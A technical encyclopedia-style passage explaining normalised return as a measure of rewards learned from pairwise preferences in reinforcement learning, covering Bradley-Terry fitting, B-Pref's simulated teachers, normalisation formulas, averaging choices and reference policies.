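# Normalised return against a ground-truth reward as a measure of learned rewards in reinforcement learning

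## How a learned reward is tested by training a policy on it

Normalised return is a score for judging a reward function learned from feedback. Researchers train an agent on the learned reward, measure the agent's behaviour with a second reward function whose formula they already know, and divide the result by what another agent earns on the same measure. The score is used in reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, and mainly in preference-based reinforcement learning, where the feedback consists of choices between pairs of short recordings.

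### Agents, rewards and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment that responds to its actions. In the Farama Foundation's freely available *Walker2D*, for example, the agent is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that has to learn to walk forwards. The *state* describes the robot's situation at a given moment in seventeen numbers, which give the height and tilt of the torso, the angles of the joints, and the speeds at which the various parts are moving. Some papers speak of observations instead of states, since an agent may see only part of the state. An *action* is the set of six torques that the robot applies at its joints for the next eight thousandths of a second. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, and is now usually a neural network. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, which lasts at most 1,000 steps, or eight seconds of simulated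 time, and ends early if the robot falls over.

Each time step also yields a reward, a single number. The walker gets one point for staying upright, plus its forward speed in metres per second, minus a penalty of at most 0.006 for large torques. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode. A walker that moves at two metres per second for the full eight seconds earns a return of about 3,000. One that stands still throughout earns about 1,000, and one that lunges forward at two metres per second but falls after 100 time steps earns about 300.

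Starting positions vary a little and policies may be partly random, so researchers work with the expected return, the average over many episodes. For a policy π and a reward function r it is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

where s and a are the state and action at step t, T is the last step, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. Setting γ to 1 leaves the plain sum, which is how Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal. Training means adjusting the policy, usually in a great many small steps, so that J(π) goes up.

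The experiments below mostly use a similar robot from the DeepMind Control Suite, a collection of simulated bodies and tasks. The robot's walking task rewards forward speed and keeping the torso upright and high enough, and every episode runs for 1,000 steps. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) keeps the reward for each step between 0 and 1, so returns lie between 0 and 1,000. *dm_control* (2020), by the suite's developers, adds that a perfect 1,000 is usually out of reach. The task was still in use in October 2026, when *TwinJEPA* (2026) tested preference-based training on it.

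### Learning the reward from comparisons

A reward for the walker's forward speed takes only a line or two of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the harder example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and nobody quite knows which function. A rough attempt will often produce a robot that scores well on the formula without doing what its designers intended. Demonstrating the task won't work either if the robot has many joints and moves nothing like a human. A person could watch the robot and give the rewards directly, but training takes hundreds or thousands of hours of the robot's experience, which is too much for a person to supervise.

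They asked people for a modest number of judgments, fitted a reward function to those judgments, and used that function to supply the rest of the rewards. The idea was older, but they scaled it up to modern neural networks. By 2023 the method had spread well beyond robots. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) called it the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models, for which people compared chatbot conversations instead of robot clips.

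For the walker, the procedure begins with a policy that mostly flails. The computer records the movement, cuts it into clips and picks pairs of clips, often those on which its current reward estimates disagree most. A person watches both clips and marks the better one, calls a tie, or declines to compare them, in which case the pair is discarded. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and their contractors typically took three to five seconds to answer.

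Next the computer fits the learned reward, r̂, a neural network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. The answers are choices between clips and contain no numbers, so something has to connect the two. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It gives the probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² as

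$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(s^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

The model adds up the predicted reward over each clip and uses the difference between the totals to calculate the probability that the person will choose the clip with the larger one. Equal totals give 50%, a difference of one point gives 73%, and a difference of three gives 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this with the Elo ratings of chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the probability that one beats the other.

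Fitting r̂ then means making the answers that people actually gave as probable as possible. Formally, the computer minimises

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\text{pairs}} \left[\, y \log p + (1-y) \log (1-p) \,\right]$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the first clip of a pair, and y is 1 if the person chose that clip, 0 if the person chose the other, and one half for a tie. Suppose the model gave the first clip 73%. If the person did choose it, the pair adds 0.31 to the loss. If the person chose the other, it adds 1.31, and the network shifts further to accommodate the surprise.

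The formula uses only the difference between the two totals. Adding a constant to r̂ at every step therefore doesn't change its predictions for clips of equal length, so comparisons cannot determine its zero point. Christiano and colleagues therefore normalised r̂ to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training on it. Because of this, a total of 400 under r̂ does not show how well the robot walks, which has to be measured another way.

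The computer then uses ordinary reinforcement learning to adjust the policy and raise its return under r̂. As the walker improves, it reaches postures and gaits that none of the earlier clips contained, and r̂'s predictions for these are unreliable. The computer therefore records new clips, collects answers to questions about them, refits r̂ and continues training. Christiano and colleagues also tried asking all the questions at the start. On the video game Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

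### Teachers that answer from a hidden reward

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips in less than an hour, using 900 human comparisons of pairs of video clips. The researchers had to judge the result by watching it, since they had no reward function for backflips. Anyone who needs a learned reward is in the same position, because a formula that could score the behaviour could also be used to train the policy.

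To measure performance, researchers therefore choose a task that does have a reward formula, such as the walker's, and hide that formula, r, from the agent. The agent learns only from answers to comparison questions. After training, the researchers use r to compute its return. Christiano and colleagues hoped that an agent trained this way would earn nearly as much under r as one trained on r directly, and with 700 answers their agent roughly did so on eight simulated robot tasks. In a follow-up, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), the agent's goal is to come as close as possible to the behaviour that a person intends. In tests with a hidden formula, r stands in for that intention.

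If an episode ends whenever the robot falls, even an agent that never sees r can learn from the ending that falling matters. Christiano and colleagues replaced these early endings with a penalty in the hidden reward, which the agent had to learn from the comparisons like the rest of the reward. Control Suite episodes avoid this problem because their length is fixed.

People can also answer the questions in these tests, as they did in some of the 2017 experiments. But people are slow, and Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) add in *B-Pref* that experimenters have no access to a person's own reward function, so they have nothing exact to score against. A simulated teacher, which is a program that answers by looking up r, avoids both problems because it answers at once and uses the same function that later scores the policy. Most earlier tests had used a simulated teacher that never erred. Lee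 and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they built teachers with human-like faults for B-Pref, their benchmark for preference-based reinforcement learning.

The six teachers are a single program with different settings. Given two clips, it adds up r over each. If both totals fall below a skip threshold, it discards the question. If the totals differ by less than an equality threshold, it answers that the clips are equally good. Otherwise it draws an answer from a more general Bradley-Terry formula,

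$$P[\sigma^i \succ \sigma^j] = \frac{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right)}{\exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^i_t, a^i_t)\right) + \exp\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{H} \gamma^{H-t} r(s^j_t, a^j_t)\right)}$$

and with probability ε it then reverses the answer. H is the length of the clip. The constant β sets how reliably the teacher picks the better clip, from a coin toss at β = 0 to perfect consistency as β grows without limit. A γ below 1 gives the early part of the clip less weight than the end.

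| Teacher | Departure from the oracle's settings | How it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None: β → ∞, γ = 1, ε = 0, both thresholds 0 | Always picks the clip with the higher total |
| Stochastic | β = 1 | Errs often on close calls, rarely on clear ones |
| Mistake | ε = 0.1 | Gives the wrong answer one time in ten |
| Skip | Skip threshold above 0 | Refuses to compare two poor clips |
| Equal | Equality threshold above 0 | Treats near-ties as ties |
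| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | Judges mainly by the end of the clip |

On the walker, a clip lasts 50 steps and can earn from 0 to 50 points. The stochastic teacher picks the worse clip 27% of the time if the totals are one point apart, and less than 1% of the time if they are five apart. The mistake teacher errs at the same rate in both cases. The myopic teacher gives the first step of a clip about 0.6% of the weight it gives the last. For the skip and equal teachers, Lee and colleagues set the threshold at a tenth of what the robot's average clip currently earns, so it rises as the robot improves. Once the walker's average return has reached 600, an average clip earns 30 points, so the skip teacher discards pairs in which neither clip reaches 3 points, and the equal teacher calls any gap smaller than 3 points a tie.

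Lee and colleagues changed one setting at a time, to isolate its effect, and gave the learning algorithms no information about which fault the teacher had. The two algorithms they tested often performed poorly with the mistake and stochastic teachers, whose answers can be wrong. Skipped questions and declared ties did little harm, and on a four-legged robot they led to better results than the oracle's perfect answers. Lee and colleagues concede that no single fault may match how real people behave. Later researchers have nonetheless used the same set of teachers, as Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) did in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*.

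### From a high score to a good reward

Metcalf and colleagues tested reward networks that also learn to predict the robot's next state. With 500 answers from the oracle teacher, one version reached a normalised return of 0.90 on the Control Suite walker, meaning that its policies earned about nine tenths of what policies trained on r earned. With 50 answers, it reached 0.62.

It is tempting to read 0.90 as a mark for r̂. But the mark belongs, in the first instance, to the way a particular set of policies behaved. To get from there to the reward function that trained them takes an argument with five premises:

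1. The number reports performance fairly. A score of 0.90 means that the walker does nearly as well as a sensible standard of good walking.
2. The learned reward caused the performance. The walker walks because r̂ gave higher rewards for walking, and nothing else in the training would have had the same effect.
3. The learned reward would do so again for a new policy. If somebody froze r̂ and trained another walker on it from scratch, that one would learn to walk too.
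4. The result does not hang on how hard the training optimised the policy. A longer run or a stronger algorithm, given the same r̂, would still produce a walker that does well under r.
5. The ground-truth reward expresses what people want. A walker that earns a high return under r is one that moves as the people concerned would like it to.

The conclusion is that the learned reward r̂ is good, meaning that people who train a policy on it can expect to get the behaviour they want.

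## The formulas for normalised return, and how averaging changes the number

Researchers use "normalised return" for at least three different calculations. The same walker can score 0.80 on one and 0.50 on another, and a choice about averaging can move a score from 0.86 to 0.99. A reader therefore needs to know how a score was calculated before judging what it shows about the learned reward, r̂. Below, π_r̂ is a policy trained on r̂, and π_r is a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, r.

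### The plain ratio

The simplest formula comes from B-Pref, where Lee and colleagues divide one average return by the other:

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{J(\pi_{\hat{r}})}{J(\pi_r)}$$

They compare the two policies once training has levelled off, and repeat the comparison with different limits on the number of questions, to see how much feedback each algorithm needs. (For their two robot-arm tasks they report success rates instead.)

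The ratio does not depend on the reward's units, since multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies both returns by ten, but it does depend on where the task's designer set zero. Suppose that π_r earns 1,000 per episode, π_r̂ earns 800 and a random policy earns 600. The ratio is 0.80. If the designer adds 1 to the reward at each of the episode's 1,000 steps, the returns become 2,000, 1,800 and 1,600, and the ratio rises to 0.90.

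The robot's behaviour has not changed. The oracle teacher would have given the same answers about clips of equal length, so r̂ and π_r̂ could have come out the same as before. Adding 9 per step instead of 1 would have produced a ratio of 0.98, and subtracting 0.8 would have produced a ratio of 0. The random policy's ratio also rises, from 0.60 to 0.80, when the designer adds 1 per step.

Real rewards contain constants of this sort. The *Walker2D* robot, for example, gets one point per step for staying upright, so a robot that stands still has a plain ratio of about a third when measured against one that walks at two metres per second.

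Negative returns cause a worse problem. Many rewards are penalties for distance from a target or for time taken. If π_r earns −100 and π_r̂ earns −150, the ratio is 1.5, which wrongly suggests that π_r̂ did better. Lee and colleagues avoid this only because Control Suite rewards are never below zero.

### Setting zero at the random policy

The usual remedy is to subtract the random policy's return above and below the line:

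$$\text{anchored score} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

The random policy now scores 0 and the best policy 1. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) used this form to test rewards learned from people's choices between routes for a delivery van, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. The map is a small grid, so a computer can work out the best policy more or less exactly. For harder tasks, researchers have to use some other strong policy instead. *D4RL* (2020), a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, uses an "expert" chosen for each group of tasks and multiplies the result by 100. A score of 0 corresponds to the average return over 100 episodes of uniformly random actions.

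Shifting the reward no longer matters, provided that all episodes have the same length. Replace r by cr + b, where c is positive, and let every episode last H steps. Without discounting, each policy's return changes from J to cJ + bH, and the score becomes

$$\frac{\left(cJ(\pi) + bH\right) - \left(cJ(\pi_{\text{random}}) + bH\right)}{\left(cJ(\pi_{\text{best}}) + bH\right) - \left(cJ(\pi_{\text{random}}) + bH\right)} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{best}}) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

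The subtractions remove b and the division removes c. Discounting changes the size of the added constant, but the constant is still the same for every policy, so it cancels. In the example above, the anchored score is 200/400 = 0.50 both before and after the designer adds 1 per step. In the example with penalties, if the random policy earns −300, the worse policy gets a sensible 0.75.

How far apart the two formulas are depends on how much a random policy earns. Write ρ for the plain ratio of the tested policy and ρ₀ for the plain ratio of the random policy, both against the same best policy. Then the anchored score is

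$$\frac{\rho - \rho_0}{1 - \rho_0}$$

A policy that earns 80% of the best return has a normalised return of 0.50 if the random policy earns 60% of the best return, and 0.79 if the random policy earns 5%.

In D4RL, subtracting the random policy's return often makes little difference. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which still uses the formula, lists −280.18 for the random policy and 12,135 for the expert on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. For a simulated hand, *Double Check Your State Before Trusting It* (2022) lists −56.51 and 2,880.57 for opening a door, and 96.26 and 3,076.83 for twirling a pen. The plain ratio would give a random policy about −2% on the door and 3% on the pen, so a good policy scores much the same with either formula. The choice of formula matters when r includes reward for things that happen whatever the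 policy does.

Anchoring doesn't fix the score of the walker that stands still, though, because a policy can beat random behaviour without doing any of the task. A *Walker2D* robot with random torques soon falls over and earns very little, so subtracting its return still leaves the motionless robot with nearly a third of the full score.

### A missing term, and episodes of unequal length

An earlier paper from the same group prints a different denominator. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, subtract the random policy's return from the numerator only:

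$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi_{\text{best}})}$$

The 2022 paper also says that optimal policies score 1, which under its formula is true only if the random policy earns exactly zero. If the best policy earned 1,000 and the random policy 600, the best policy would score 0.40, and no policy could reach the paper's threshold of 0.9 for near-optimal behaviour. If the random policy's return were negative and the best policy's positive, the scores would be too high. The rest of the paper's description of the measure fits the anchored form, which the 2025 paper prints in full, so the missing term is probably a misprint, but anyone who copies the 2022 formula will get different numbers.

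The cancellation works only when episodes have a fixed length, as the same delivery task shows. The van loses 1 point per move. It gains 50 points for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Suppose the best policy arrives in 10 moves, the tested policy arrives in 20, and the random policy hits a sheep on its tenth move.

| Added to each step | Best policy | Tested policy | Random policy | Anchored score |
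|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 30 | −60 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 50 | 50 | −50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 60 | 70 | −40 | 1.10 |

The slower van collects the bonus 20 times and the faster one only 10 times, so the constant no longer cancels. With 2 points added, each move earns a net reward of 1, so a van does best by never arriving. The problem is in the changed reward rather than the formula, because the added constant has changed which behaviour r rewards, and the policy in the "best" column is no longer the best. This problem affects *Walker2D* episodes but not Control Suite episodes, which have a fixed length.

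### Averages over the course of training

Metcalf and colleagues cite B-Pref for their normalised return, but they print another formula. In the notation used here it is

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} \frac{r\left(s_t, \pi_{\hat{r}}(a_t)\right)}{r\left(s_t, \pi_r(a_t)\right)}$$

where T is the number of training steps or episodes. Taken literally, it divides the reward for a single action by the reward for another action in the same state, although two different policies will hardly ever pass through the same states. Since Metcalf and colleagues call the results normalised returns, the natural reading is that t runs over points in the training and that each fraction compares what the two policies earn at that point. On that reading, their 0.90 for the Control Suite walker is an average over the whole of training, and the finished walker may have done better or worse.

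Four invented checkpoints show how much this can matter.

| Checkpoint | Return of π_r | Return of π_r̂ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 500 | 400 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 900 | 700 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 |

The normalised return at the last checkpoint is 0.90. Averaging each column of returns before dividing gives 537.5/625 = 0.86, while averaging the four ratios gives 0.99. The policy trained on the learned reward had a lower return than the one trained on the real reward at every checkpoint after the first, but a reader who saw only the 0.99 would conclude that the learned reward was as good as the real one.

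The results differ because dividing the averages weights each checkpoint by the return of π_r at that point, which gives the first checkpoint 4% of the weight. The mean of ratios gives it 25%, although neither robot can do much yet. If the first reference return were 10 instead of 100, the first ratio would be 15 and the mean of ratios would be 4.37. Dividing the averages would give 0.89, and the last checkpoint would still give 0.90.

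These accidents push the score up more than down, because with positive returns a ratio can rise without limit but cannot fall below zero. If two equally good learners each earn either 50 or 150 at an early checkpoint, with even odds, the possible ratios are 1, 1, 3 and 1/3, which average 1.33. Rewards that can be negative make the problem worse. A HalfCheetah policy starts with a return of around −280, and the ratio swings wildly as the reference return passes through zero on its way up.

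An agent can also get a head start unrelated to r̂. In Metcalf and colleagues' main experiments, the preference-trained agents spend their first 9,000 steps practising varied movements, before any learned reward is used. If the reference agent begins without such practice, the early ratios will make the learned reward look better than it is.

Even with well-behaved denominators, an average over training mixes how fast a policy learned with how good it became. One run might reach 60% of the reference return at all four checkpoints, while another reaches 0% at the first, 40% at the second, and 100% at the last two. Both average 0.60, but only the second run ends with a useful reward and policy.

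Averages are also harder to interpret in preference-based training, because r̂ itself keeps changing. In *Hindsight Priors for Reward Learning from Human Preferences*, Verma and Metcalf (2024) had 10 answers about the walker after 30,000 training steps and 20 after 50,000. An average over a run like this scores a series of reward functions, most of which the researchers have replaced by the end.

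Averaging return over training is reasonable if the question is how quickly a method learns. Verma and Metcalf say they care about how well and how quickly a policy maximises the hidden reward, and Metcalf and colleagues wanted to reduce the number of answers needed. But the number is easy to misread when it appears without its formula. With 50 answers, one of Metcalf and colleagues' reward networks scored 0.66 on the walker, which their abstract describes as recovering 66% of the performance of a policy trained on the ground-truth reward. Most readers will take that to mean performance at the end of training.

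Other researchers report the highest score that a policy reached at any point in training. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) examined two algorithms, DER and CURL, that learn Atari video games from two to three hours of play. CURL had appeared better, but its developers had used a scoring rule of this kind and DER's had not. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's rule, it scored far above CURL's published results. Another drawback for learned rewards is that finding the best checkpoint requires the ground-truth reward, which nobody has outside a test.

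### Averages over tasks and runs

Training depends on chance, such as the network's random starting weights, so researchers repeat each experiment with different random seeds. Agarwal and colleagues found that 3 to 10 runs per task were typical. Researchers then have to summarise all these runs, usually across several tasks, in one or two numbers.

The main ways to combine scores across tasks are the mean, the median and the interquartile mean. The mean averages the scores of all tasks. The median averages each task's runs, then takes the middle one of these averages. The interquartile mean pools all runs from all tasks, drops the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest.

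Metcalf and colleagues' results show how much these can differ. They tested two versions of their reward network, distillation and contrastive, on five tasks with two amounts of feedback each. Both versions worked on the three tasks with walking or running robots, but the distillation version collapsed on the two robot-arm tasks. Their table gives a mean of 0.47 for distillation, which fits only if each collapse counts as zero. The other figures here are calculated from the ten averages in the table, as it doesn't list the individual runs.

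| Summary of the ten conditions | Distillation | Contrastive |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, with collapses as zero | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Median, with collapses as zero | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Interquartile mean, with collapses as zero | 0.47 | 0.64 |
| Mean of the six conditions without a collapse | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The distillation version is clearly worse, equally good or slightly better, depending on which summary is used. The median shows no difference because four failures out of ten do not change the middle of the list. Agarwal and colleagues object to the median for this reason and because it is unstable. They trained five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari games and found that the median needed about 50 to 100 runs to stabilise. For one algorithm, increasing the number of runs from 5 to 100 changed the expected median by 0.03, more than a third of its advantage over another algorithm.

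Means have the opposite weakness, since one extreme result can dominate them. On the Atari game James Bond, two algorithms improved on a random player's score by more than 50 times as much as a human did, and this one game raised their means over 55 games. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend the interquartile mean, which ignores such outliers but still drops when nearly half the tasks fail. Lee and colleagues followed this advice in B-Pref.

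However, discarding the worst quarter of the runs can hide failures that matter when judging a learned reward. Suppose that eight policies out of ten score 0.95 and the other two score 0. The interquartile mean is 0.95, which doesn't reflect the two failures. Somebody who plans to train a robot once on this reward would want to know about the one-in-five chance of scoring 0. The ordinary mean, 0.76, at least partly reflects that risk.

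Agarwal and colleagues also recommend a performance profile, a curve that shows what fraction of runs scored above each possible value, which would make the failures here easy to see. Counting near-optimal results, as Knox and Hatgis-Kessell do, gives the point on that curve at 0.9. Outliers can't distort this count, but it hides any differences between runs on the same side of the threshold. For example, when Knox and colleagues compared two assumptions about how people choose between clips, both led to near-optimal policies every time once the training sets were large, but the average returns still favoured one of them in nearly every case.

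Any summary comes from a limited number of runs, so it needs a margin of error, which Agarwal and colleagues estimate with a bootstrap. They draw N runs at random from each task's N runs, allowing repeats, and recalculate the summary. They do this thousands of times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. In their tests, this worked well with ten runs per task, but with three the intervals were too narrow. When they applied intervals to published results on six Control Suite tasks, most algorithms did not consistently beat the ones they were supposed to improve on.

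Metcalf and colleagues report standard deviations, which measure how much individual runs vary. The walker's average of 0.90 has a standard deviation of 0.17 over ten runs. If the runs are roughly normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval for the average is about 0.78 to 1.02.

The reference return is also an estimate. Suppose that π_r would average 1,000 over many runs but averages 950 in the few that were carried out. A policy that earns 800 then gets a plain ratio of 0.84 instead of 0.80. With a random return of 600, its anchored score rises from 0.50 to 0.57, a larger change because subtracting the random return makes the denominator smaller. An interval based only on the tested policy's runs does not account for this error. D4RL papers all normalise with the same fixed pair of reference returns, which makes their scores comparable, though any error in the pair affects them all.

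### Clipped scores

A few disastrous runs can stretch a graph until everything else on it looks flat. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, dealt with this by cutting scores off at both ends. They start from a flawed reward written by hand and use comparisons to correct it. Their scale is of the anchored kind, with 1 for a policy trained on the ground-truth reward, but the zero is an existing policy instead of a random one. In their traffic task, for example, it is a policy that imitates a few recordings of human driving. (They call this the reference policy, a term that here means the policy at the top of the scale.)

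They clip each run's score to between −1 and 1, then average three runs. If the runs scored 0.9, 0.8 and −10, the plain average would be −2.77, but the clipped average would be 0.23. The graph would show the method beating the existing policy, even though one of the three runs did far worse than that policy. Clipping high scores lowers the average. Runs of 1.3, 1.0 and 0.4 average 0.90 before clipping and 0.80 after.

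Agarwal and colleagues propose the optimality gap, which is the average amount by which runs fall short of a score of 1, ignoring any surplus above 1. This makes sense if scoring above 1 has little value. But the measure puts no lower limit on scores, so a score of −10 still counts in full.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say they clip scores for visual clarity, and note that any score below 0 is already worse than the existing policy. An appendix plots the returns without scaling or clipping, which shows how badly the worst runs did. They also ran six more seeds for each method that learns from comparisons, and summarised each method's nine runs with the interquartile mean, which drops the two best and two worst. In three of the four environments, all but traffic control, their method beat every rival by a statistically significant margin at one or more stages of training.

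## What the reference policy counts as full marks

Each formula above divides by the return of a reference policy, and the choice of that policy can matter more than the choice of formula. On one simulated kitchen task, a policy that learned from human comparisons scores 0.95 against one reasonable reference and 4.49 against another.

### Four possible references

The most demanding reference is the optimal policy, π\*, which earns the highest expected return that any policy can earn under r. With π\* at the top of the scale, the anchored score is a restatement of regret, the return that a policy gives up compared with the best one:

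$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})} = 1 - \frac{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\text{random}})}$$

A score of 0.9 means that the policy misses a tenth of the possible improvement over random behaviour. Apart from measurement error, no policy can score above 1. But π\* is available only for small problems like the delivery van's grid. A walking robot's joints can take any angle and any speed, so a computer can't work through every state.

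Most researchers therefore use π_r, trained with the same algorithm and for the same number of steps as the policy under test. The score then measures only how much return the agent lost by learning from r̂ instead of r. A score of 1 means that training on r̂ worked as well as training on r, but both policies may still be bad. Suppose π_r earns 600 on a task where 1,000 is possible. A policy trained on r̂ that also earns 600 gets a plain ratio of 1, although it misses 40% of the available return. A perfect policy would score 1.67.

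An expert policy or a human player is a better reference for judging whether the agent has reached a level that somebody already considers good. D4RL's scores use an expert policy in this way, but they combine the faults of the learned reward with those of the algorithm and the data. *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. A policy trained on a reward learned from people's comparisons scored 42.3 out of 100 on D4RL's scale, and a policy trained on r, with the same algorithm and recordings, scored only 44.3. Measured against the policy trained on r, the learned reward scores 0.95, so most of the gap to the expert was not due to r̂.

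Finally, researchers can use the best policy found so far as the reference. This is good enough for ranking methods, but the scale changes whenever somebody finds a better policy, and a lucky run can set it. If ten equally good policies have returns that average 1,000 with a standard deviation of 100, the best of the ten will earn about 1,154 on average. A typical policy then scores 0.87, even though it is as good as the reference.

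### Scores above 1

Other policies can beat π_r and so score above 1. Metcalf and colleagues report that four methods reached a normalised return of 1.10 on the Control Suite's quadruped, a four-legged walking robot, with 500 answers from the oracle teacher. Two were Metcalf and colleagues' own reward networks. The others were RUNE, which sends the robot to explore where several reward networks disagree, and Meta-Reward-Net, which adjusts the reward according to how well the policy is doing. At face value, 500 answers about r were more useful for training than r itself, which the reference agent received at every step for a million steps.

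Noise could account for this. The standard deviations are 0.20 or 0.21 over ten runs, which gives each average a 95% confidence interval of about 0.95 to 1.25. Noise could also raise all four scores at once, because they have the same denominator, which would be too low if the reference runs happened to go badly. The averaging formula and the preference-trained agents' early practice, both discussed above, could also raise the scores.

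Noise is a weaker explanation for the results with 2,000 answers. Both of Metcalf and colleagues' networks scored 1.3, with intervals of roughly 1.1 to 1.5, although these were still calculated as if the reference return were exact. The highest score in their tables is 1.6, for a version of the contrastive network with a teacher that gives some wrong answers at random. With the oracle as teacher, the same version scored 1.0. It's hard to see why wrong answers would give a more accurate copy of r, so a score like 1.6 probably reflects something other than accuracy.

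### Weak references

A policy can also score above 1 because the reference is poor. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) has the clearest cases. They fitted rewards to an oracle's answers about recorded behaviour, trying five ways of choosing which questions to ask. They then trained policies on the recordings with advantage-weighted regression, which imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those that turned out well. They used the anchored score multiplied by 100, with a policy trained on r as the reference. The last column below is calculated from the others.

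| Recordings | Return of random policy | Return of policy trained on r | Best score of the five | Return behind that score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen-complete | 0.0 | 0.3 | 158.8 | About 0.5 |
| HalfCheetah-expert | −285.8 | 467.8 | 176.4 | 1,044 |
| HalfCheetah-medium | −285.8 | 4,096.0 | 103.0 | 4,227 |

The policy with the highest score, 176.4, earned about a quarter as much as the one that scored 103.0. Both controlled the same robot, and the first learned from "expert" recordings, which show much better running than the "medium" recordings used for the second. But the algorithm learned very little from the expert recordings, even with r. It did slightly better when the researchers replaced every reward with a constant. D4RL's own expert earns 12,135, so the 176.4 policy scores about 11 on D4RL's scale.

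The kitchen task asks a robot arm to change the state of several objects, such as a kettle, a microwave and a light switch. D4RL treats a return of 4 as full marks. If the 0.3 is in the same units, the reference policy earned less than a tenth of full marks, and the policy with a normalised score of 158.8 earned about an eighth. Because the 0.3 is rounded, the extra 58.8 points could represent an improvement in return of anywhere from 0.15 to 0.21. The average is over three runs.

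A reference whose return is close to the random policy's also magnifies ordinary variation, because the denominator of the anchored score is then small. The five ways of choosing questions scored between 94.4 and 103.0 on the medium recordings and between 86.0 and 176.4 on the expert recordings. The spread in scores was more than ten times as large on the expert recordings, but the spread in raw returns was less than twice as large, at about 680 points against 380. If the reference earns exactly what the random policy earns, the score is undefined, and if it earns less, the score's sign reverses.

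Shin and colleagues suggest that on the kitchen task their method shaped the reward, making it easier to learn from than r. That may be right, but 158.8 is the best of five scores, the worst of which was 48.5. With such a weak reference and so few runs, we can't conclude much about the learned reward.

A policy can beat π_r even when no reward is learned. An and colleagues' own method trains a policy directly on people's choices, by moving its actions closer to those in the preferred clips and further from those in the rejected ones. On a simulated hand that has to twirl a pen, using recordings of human demonstrations, it scored 76.3 on D4RL's scale. Two standard offline algorithms, IQL and CQL, scored 53.8 and 44.2 when trained on r. The method's normalised return is therefore 1.42 against IQL and 1.73 against CQL. An and colleagues suspect that IQL and CQL do badly here because they have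 to estimate the value of each possible action, and the hand has 24 separate controls. IQL's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36.9 over five runs.

The simplest protection against a misleading score is to print the reference policy's raw return beside it. A reader who saw 467.8 next to 4,096.0 would not take a score of 176.4 as a strong result.

### Rewards that are easier to learn from

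r̂ may also really be better to train on than r, even when the resulting policies are evaluated with r. A reward determines which behaviour is best and guides the agent towards it during training, and it can do the first perfectly but the second badly. For example, if a robot earns a point only when it reaches the far side of a maze, the best policy is clear, but an agent that moves at random may never earn the point and so never learn anything.

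Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to improve the guidance without changing which behaviour is best. The designer picks any function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to each state, and adds the discounted change in potential to the reward at every step:

$$r'(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = r(s_t, a_t) + \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

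Over an episode, the added terms nearly all cancel, because each state's potential enters once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\left(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right) = \gamma^{T+1}\,\Phi(s_{T+1}) - \Phi(s_0)$$

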